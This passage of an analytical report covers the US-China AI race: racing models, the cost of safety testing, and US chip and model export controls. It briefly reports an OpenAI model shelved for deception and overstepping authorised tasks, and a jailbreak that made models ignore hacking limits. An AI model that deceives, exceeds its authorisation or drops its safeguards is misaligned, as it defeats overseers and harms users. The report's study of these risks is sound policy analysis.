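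The test is crude because it treats a Chinese lead and a catastrophe as separate outcomes, although a Chinese lead might itself cause a catastrophe. It also compares only racing with slowing down. More efficient safety work or better protection against theft could make a Chinese lead less likely without making a catastrophe more likely, and such a measure would pass the test for any k above zero.

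### What caution costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American AI safety bills. They would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would take to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

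Alexander concluded that the rules would add 2% to training costs, shrinking a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. AI methods are becoming six times as efficient every year, so a 2% increase is equivalent to a delay of ln 1.02 / ln 6 = 0.011 years, or four days. If the rules added 20%, ten times his estimate, the United States would still lose only about five weeks. Some rules could lengthen the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and better protection would make it harder for China to steal the weights.

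These figures cover the cost of looking for problems. Finding one costs much more, because the developer may have to delay, retrain or abandon the model. For example, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

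Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a new flagship model. China did not catch up during the delay, and by December the best American models had widened their lead. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the decision, since few companies want an assistant that deceives them. But the case shows that a leading developer can reject a finished model and remain near the frontier.

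Nobody knows how long complete safety would take to achieve. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's methods were far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, even in the models of July 2026. The present American lead might be long enough if better methods need a few more months of work, but if they need five years, no lead that anyone expects would be enough, and only an agreement or a common slowdown could provide the time. Alexander's 1% figure is a good reply to people who say basic testing would hand the race to China, but it is little help in estimating what it would take to solve the hardest problems.

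### Are American developers more careful?

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader is careful, and American companies appear more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic reports that three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations, and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also reports that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than the leading American models.

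Chinese laboratories also often publish the weights of capable models, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so the difference in practice is larger than refusal rates suggest. But it may be narrowing. Anthropic itself says that more researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles now worry about the risks, and that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models closed.

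Most of this evidence concerns misuse. Whether a model refuses malicious requests does not establish whether it would pursue aims of its own. American developers have published much more about their own misalignment tests than Chinese developers have, but METR's review shows how much those tests leave uncertain. The 94% and 8% figures therefore support the claim that a Chinese lead would make misuse more likely, but not the claim that China is 12 times as likely to lose control of AI.

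Chinese developers may also be less careful because they are behind. A company with little compute and a better-funded rival has more reason to skip tests than the market leader. If this explains much of the difference in how careful Chinese and American developers are, a Chinese developer with a comfortable lead would become more careful, and an American company trying to catch up would become less careful.

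### American companies racing each other

OpenAI's nearest rivals are Anthropic and Google, not a Chinese company. So when an American company decides how long to test a model, the lead that matters is its small one over another American company. A much longer lead over China would not change that lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this rivalry adds to the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In the model, companies that race take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the share of compute each may use for research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls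 to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the companies' behaviour to that speed. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and comparing them is more informative than their individual values. Gan also finds that when a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the related result that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed.

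On 29 September 2026 the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

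The objection is right that a lead over China will not by itself make American companies careful, but a lead would help if a rule bound every American company. Such a rule would remove their fear of losing to each other and leave only the fear of losing to China. The longer the lead, the stricter that rule can be. But there are limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on rival countries, calculates that a follower who kept racing would overtake a leader moving at the 69-month pace after about 14 months.

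### Spending the lead on speed

A leader could also use its advantage to go faster. This cannot happen in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader always wants to be as safe as its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give the leader a reason to keep going. They study two companies whose profits grow with their own capability and shrink with their rival's. They suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

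Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and λ a measure of the disaster risk from racing. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

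- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Both companies would do better if both held back. But if the follower is certain to keep racing, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its present profit by racing and 0.3396 by letting the follower catch up, so it races for a gain of 1.5%.

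The leader's choice also depends on how far safety research has fallen behind. If the gap is small, the leader may pause until safety research catches up. If the gap is large, waiting would cost too much profit, so the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger. A company would therefore use its lead for caution only if a short pause were enough. Governments might behave better, since they have more to lose than profits. But a government that thought superintelligence was a few months away could reason the same way.

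In Gan's model of rival countries, most of the benefit of a longer lead comes from using it to pause for longer. Under the same pessimistic assumptions about risk, the chance of catastrophe is 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months. If the leader's ideas reached the follower half as fast, the follower would need about three months longer to catch up. The risk would then fall to 25% if the leader still paused for 12 months, and to 18% if it used the extra time to extend the pause.

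There is a little evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a game in pairs. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which paid more and moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

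The two researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that cautious people would choose the safe option more often. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that after a round in which both players chose the safe option, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing the unsafe one by about a quarter. An opponent's unsafe choice had a stronger effect, raising the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%. But players who had just made an unsafe choice did not become more careful when they were ahead.

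This fits the idea that a lead helps careful leaders more than reckless ones. The evidence is weak, because the effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant and was not significant in another version of the analysis. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

### How the follower may respond

In the same experiment, participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. A larger American lead could have this effect on China. The race model is only partly reassuring. In it, a follower that is far enough behind chooses to stay behind, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a Chinese laboratory that came second would still finish its AI system, perhaps with few precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters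 compared with the winner's.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when the state that is behind in a race, the follower, will use a technology before knowing how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls when the follower catches up, so a close race is safer than a moderate lead.

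The United States and China may be near the dangerous combination, because their governments distrust each other and China is capable enough to believe that a gamble could succeed. A lead of half a year might therefore be worse than a tie or a lead of several years. This is the most serious objection to the idea that every extra month of lead makes the world safer, and it also applies while a country is trying to turn a short lead into a long one.

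Roussel and colleagues come to a similar result with a model of two states, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly equal and the winner gains a lot, both race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely harmful. With a larger gap, the leader (here the United States) may pause while the follower (China) continues, since the follower sees a small chance of overtaking a cautious rival. Both pause only if both consider the harm from losing control great enough.

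Greater fear of catastrophe may not be enough to make rivals cautious either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when a disaster would hit both rivals, they may race however large it is. The clearest case is when each expects the other to deploy a dangerous system anyway. Each then sees the disaster as equally likely whatever it does, and its choice seems to affect only its chance of winning the prize for coming first. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because in their model a state that pauses can reduce the danger.

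Other developers could also take advantage of the leaders' caution. Rendall and colleagues point out that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could afford a frontier model today. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a leader that waits long enough will have more than one follower to worry about.

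How the United States gains its lead therefore matters as much as how long the lead is. If American companies develop AI faster, they have less time for safety work, while China remains just as capable and has a new reason to hurry. If the United States instead limits China's compute, the lead can grow without faster American development, and China has less chance of winning by cutting corners. But China could become more hostile if it sees the restrictions as an attempt to keep it down, and more hostility makes the race more dangerous in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford.

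## What US export controls restrict

The United States limits China's compute mainly by requiring licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods, software and technology that companies may not supply to certain countries or buyers without its permission. It refuses almost every application for some items and decides case by case on others, so a licence requirement can amount to a ban or only a delay. The rules also cover listed chips made abroad with American technology or machines, so many foreign companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, have to follow them.

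### How the Bureau judges a chip

The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

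| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |

Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds twice as high as those the Bureau counts, because Nvidia assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations and the Bureau does not.

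The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could easily avoid the TPP threshold by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones and connecting them. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needs a licence if its density is at least 3.2, and a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needs one if its density is at least 1.6. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

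TPP is a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them. A chip has to read the model's active weights from memory to produce each fragment of text. If these weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, can read them about 48 times per second, and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore answer a single user faster than the H100, although its TPP is only 15% as high. The H100's extra processing power matters when it serves many users at once.

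### Chips, memory and machines

Controls on finished chips are meant to keep China from assembling the large clusters that train frontier models or simulate weapons. Smugglers evade these controls by selling through intermediaries in other countries and lying about the final user. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

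AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The Bureau restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024 because Huawei and other Chinese designers could otherwise combine domestic processors with the best foreign memory. Buyers can get around the restriction by stockpiling memory before a rule takes effect or by removing it from products they are allowed to import.

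Controls on chipmaking machines are supposed to stop China from producing its own substitutes. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American machines to advanced chip factories in China and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023. A Chinese company may still buy machines for an older production line and use them to make more advanced chips, or order machines through a subsidiary that no government has listed.

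A ban on servicing would affect the many foreign machines that China already owns, including those ASML sold years ago. These machines need spare parts, software and skilled technicians, and without these a factory's output would gradually fall. Chinese engineers could learn to do some of the repairs, but that would take time.

### Named companies

The Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence for goods that others in the same country could buy freely. Huawei has been on it since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and Z.ai since January 2025. The list lets officials act against a particular company without cutting off a whole industry, but a listed company can order through a new firm or an unlisted partner.

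In 2024 analysts found circuits made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. The Bureau responded in January 2025 by telling chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they show otherwise. The Bureau's November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

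### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia or Singapore. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", so the phrase covers ordinary AI chips too.

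"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s or H200s. Running at 40% of their full 16-bit speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common benchmark for a very large training run. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to test ideas or serve a modest number of customers, but not to train the largest models.

Morrison Foerster explain that data centres count together towards the limit if their operator links them to work as one. A company could stay below the limit by renting from many unconnected centres, though this would be more useful for running models than for training a large one. It could also hide behind an intermediary, so the rule requires data centres and chip sellers to check who owns their customers. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so a customer could also evade the rule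 by lying about its purpose.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller files reports. The Bureau threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Controls on AI models

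On 12 June 2026 the Bureau ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible jailbreak, a way to get the models to ignore their limits on hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. By 1 July, when they wrote, the government had reversed its decision on Fable 5 but had restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

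The order was meant to keep a dangerous hacking tool away from foreign attackers, wherever they were. Such an order is hard to enforce because users can disguise their location or use someone else's account. It also affects people inside the United States, because letting a foreign employee use controlled technology can count as an export. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. The order would have shut out a smaller share, because some have since become American citizens.

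Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that foreign customers learn from sudden bans not to depend on American AI. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. The order is very unlikely to have caused the release, since the model must have taken months to build, but it gave Z.ai a good sales argument.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which never took effect, would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models.

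### How the rules changed

| Date | Change | Reason for the change | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for machines used in advanced factories | Officials feared that China would use AI and supercomputers to develop weapons | Preventing military use, keeping a lead |
| October 2023 | Density limits, and no more exemption for chips with slow connections | Nvidia had slowed the connections between its chips for China, but not the chips | Preventing military use |
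| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 more kinds of machine; 140 companies listed | China was learning to make AI chips at home | Preventing military use, slowing China's chip industry |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule, with licences worldwide | Chips were reaching China through other countries | Keeping a lead |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | The H20's fast memory and connections could serve a Chinese supercomputer | Preventing military use |
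| May 2025 | Government drops the diffusion rule | Industry and partner countries protested | Selling American technology |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trade talks with China and lobbying by Nvidia | Bargaining, revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 | A summit with Xi Jinping and more lobbying | Revenue, market share |
| June 2026 | Limits on foreign access to American frontier models | A possible jailbreak | Preventing cyberattacks |
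| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Chinese companies were renting chips they could not import | Preventing military use |

The 2022 rule applied only to powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced this speed to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800, a version of the A100 for China with the same total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security then stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict.

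The diffusion rule would have divided the world into three groups. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy, and China would have remained cut off. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not formally repeal the rule until 18 months later, in the remote-access rule.

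The timing of the remote-access rule also had a political cause. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal that had just led Huang to resign. He was back in office by the December hearing.

### Aims that conflict

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The rules that followed had the narrower official purpose of keeping American technology out of Chinese weapons, military AI and surveillance. The two aims are hard to separate in practice, because the same chips can train a commercial model and a military one. But a government concerned only with military use could reasonably license sales to trustworthy civilian buyers, while a government trying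 to preserve a general lead has reason to refuse those buyers too.

Revenue gives the US government a reason to allow chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and for the H200 the share rose to 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia sent the chips through the United States and the government collected a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, which would have brought in at most $600 million at that rate, a small sum for a government that considers AI decisive for national security.

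Huang argued for selling chips to China because, if Nvidia kept its market share there, Chinese developers would have less reason to help Huawei improve its own chips and software. Selling could serve American power in the long run, but it gives China more compute now, when the American lead depends most on China's shortage of it.

Bargaining creates a further conflict, since a control is useful in negotiations only if the government is willing to relax it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed H20 sales to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 the government had considered the H20 too dangerous to sell without a licence. Eight months later Trump allowed a chip with nearly seven times its total processing performance (TPP), though the chips had not become less useful to the Chinese military. When Trump and Xi met again in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump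 over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

The disagreement seems to have reached the Bureau of Industry and Security itself. Three people told The Information that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In November the Bureau took the unusual step of announcing that other departments had written its new rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

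### What companies may sell to China today

| Item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Licence required, normally refused |
| H200 and weaker controlled chips | Licence required, decided case by case |
| Chips below the TPP and density limits | Mostly no licence for ordinary civilian buyers |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Licence required, normally refused |
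| EUV machines | Not available, because the Netherlands does not permit sales |
| Older chipmaking machines | Some sales allowed, depending on the machine and the factory |
| Remote access to advanced chips abroad | Licence required for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with a combined TPP above 12 million |
| AI models | No general licence requirement, but the government can issue orders to particular companies |

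These rules apply to ordinary commercial buyers. Companies on the Entity List and military users face stricter ones.

Since January 2026, the United States has reviewed license applications to export the H200 to China case by case. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and a company may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as to American customers.

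The H200 can legally be sold to China with a licence, but a licence does not guarantee a sale. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, so it discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

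Data centres that supplied Chinese companies with significant compute before the new rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they risk future export restrictions. The Bureau also suggests that some earlier arrangements were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster considers its reasoning open to challenge.

The November rule abolished the category that the diffusion rule had created for model weights. Export controls therefore generally allow American companies to sell access to their models in China, though Anthropic, for one, refuses to.

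### What Congress may add

Three bills would turn much of this policy into law and leave the president less room to relax it. Their supporters moved them into the annual defence bill in July 2026, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text.

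The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. Other advanced chips, such as the H200, could still be sold to China under licences, but Congress would have 30 days to block each one, even if the president wanted the sale. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

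The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require sellers to track the location of advanced chips abroad or monitor their stocks. Nvidia has already said it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for government audits. Tracking would make it harder to move a chip to China unnoticed, but would not show who was using it over the internet.

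The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, including those made by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls with those of the US. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. Negotiators have since softened the servicing ban, so ASML could maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. How much this would slow Chinese chip production depends on how often Washington granted it.

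## Whether export controls have held China back

Export controls can hold China back only if three things are true. Chinese developers must be short of compute, so that losing chips makes their models less capable. China must be unable to make enough good chips itself for some years. And smuggling, remote access and distillation must be too limited to make up for the missing chips. The evidence for the first two is good. The third was doubtful until at least the autumn of 2026, when the US government restricted remote access. The overall effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the models that China would have built with unlimited chips.

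### Are Chinese developers short of compute?

Executives at Chinese AI companies say that export controls are holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited compute the most severe problem and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Gregory Allen, then an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quoted both men at the Senate hearing where Chhabra also testified. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact.

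These executives' statements are fairly credible. The executives want to buy the chips, so they have a reason to complain, but they are also telling investors that their companies are at a disadvantage and contradicting the Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile.

According to Allen, Liang also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute for the same result. If AI methods become six times as efficient every year, needing twice the compute equals a delay of ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years, or about five months, and needing four times the compute equals a delay of about nine months. This is close to the American lead that Epoch AI measured up to 2025.

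Less efficient training methods or poorer data, which chip controls affect only indirectly, probably explain part of the penalty. Allen attributes all of it to the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for China. But the H800 does 16-bit calculations as fast as the H100 and is slower only at exchanging data with other chips. That would double the compute needed only if the chips spent half their time waiting.

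More recent evidence comes from delays. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses access to computing power abroad. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its present speed and fall another six months behind every year. The Business Times also reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that the remote-access rule could delay it into 2027. Both reports are more specific than general complaints about chips, but they rely on unnamed people, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which goes further than the new rule.

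The main evidence that the controls have not held China back is the quality of Chinese models. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them when DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025. Chang reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026) that by June 2026 Chinese developers were moving to models with more than a trillion parameters despite the restrictions. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed a month later.

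Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, answered Mallaby in the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He thinks a developer could still build a fairly good model in 2025 with relatively few chips, but that the controls hurt more over time because each generation of models needs more chips. He also thinks China would have built some of the world's largest data centres if it had been able to buy the chips.

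The wider gap at the end of 2026 fits McGuire's prediction, but it has other possible causes, including better American methods and safeguards against distillation. His argument is also hard to refute, because he can explain any good Chinese model by saying the controls need more time or have loopholes. It therefore matters whether the loopholes were large enough to explain China's success.

### Can China make enough chips itself?

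Huawei is the clearest case of a control working. In mid-2019 it launched the Ascend 910, an AI chip that TSMC made with its 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced in the world. Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until the A100 in 2020. Beijing had also ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years, which created a large potential market for Huawei. Then the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could not meet the demand.

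SMIC could not replace TSMC. It reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018 but never received it, and Allen says SMIC has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. Anthropic says China cannot make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale either. Huawei may therefore design a good chip but lack the factory and the memory to produce it in large numbers.

China has made more progress with other chipmaking machines. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes the controls, reports that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from below 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Chinese companies now supply about 40% of the machines for etching patterns into silicon and for depositing thin films on it. Since December 2025, factories seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

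These figures include machines for older chips, where Chinese factories have expanded most. A factory also needs a machine for every step, so even with a good Chinese etching machine, it still needs one that can print fine patterns. The progress matters more for the 2030s than for the next two years.

Huawei's output is forecast to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. This suggests that China cannot replace American chips soon, and that Chinese developers who want to keep up have to get them some other way. It does not mean that Chinese production is shrinking, because Huawei's share would halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same.

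### Smuggled and rented chips

Some developers have bought smuggled chips. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May 2026 on chips that Nvidia may not sell to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum would buy roughly 40,000 to 100,000 chips at $25,000 to $60,000 each, the price range Allen gives. The servers would contain somewhat fewer, since their price also covers other expensive parts.

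Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling happens. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged it before. Senator Elizabeth Warren confronted him with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after it inspected the company's data centres and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want inspectors to look at some of the boxes. He maintained, however, that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Because Huang had a strong incentive to play the problem down, his admission is strong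 evidence that smuggling exists, but it does not show how many chips have reached China.

Renting computing power was easier and, until November, mostly legal. McGuire said in the CFR podcast that DeepSeek could legally have trained its V4 model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers. The Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South East Asia on chips they could not import. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers do this.

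The Internet Governance Project reports that by March 2026 ByteDance was working with a company called Aolani Cloud on one of these projects, a Malaysian installation of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips costing more than $2.5 billion. China's total computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, the Malaysian project alone would equal about 5% of it.

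The next table shows how long such quantities of chips would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations at 40% of their full 16-bit speed. The times for the smuggling case and the American data centre are based on the assumption that their chips were as fast as H100s.

| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 760 H100s, about the most a Chinese company may now rent abroad without a licence | more than 10 years |
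| 40,000 chips, the low estimate for the Supermicro case | 73 days |
| 36,000 B200s, ByteDance's project in Malaysia | 36 days |
| 200,000 chips, the largest AI data centre in March 2025 | 15 days |

So Chinese developers could get enough American chips for very large training runs without legally importing any. The reports about DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance suggest that leading Chinese developers had many of the chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. The quality of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models would be evidence against the controls only if their developers had done without advanced American chips.

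From Washington's point of view, rented chips are better than smuggled ones because it can cut off access to them. McGuire describes this as an old argument for letting Chinese companies use American data centres, and the November rule tested it. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand. ByteDance's Malaysian project is more than 100 times as large as the new limit, so it would need a licence unless it qualified for the exemption for recommendation systems. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, has many such systems.

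### Distillation as a substitute for chips

Distillation gives Chinese developers some of the benefits of American compute without access to the chips. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own supply of training data.

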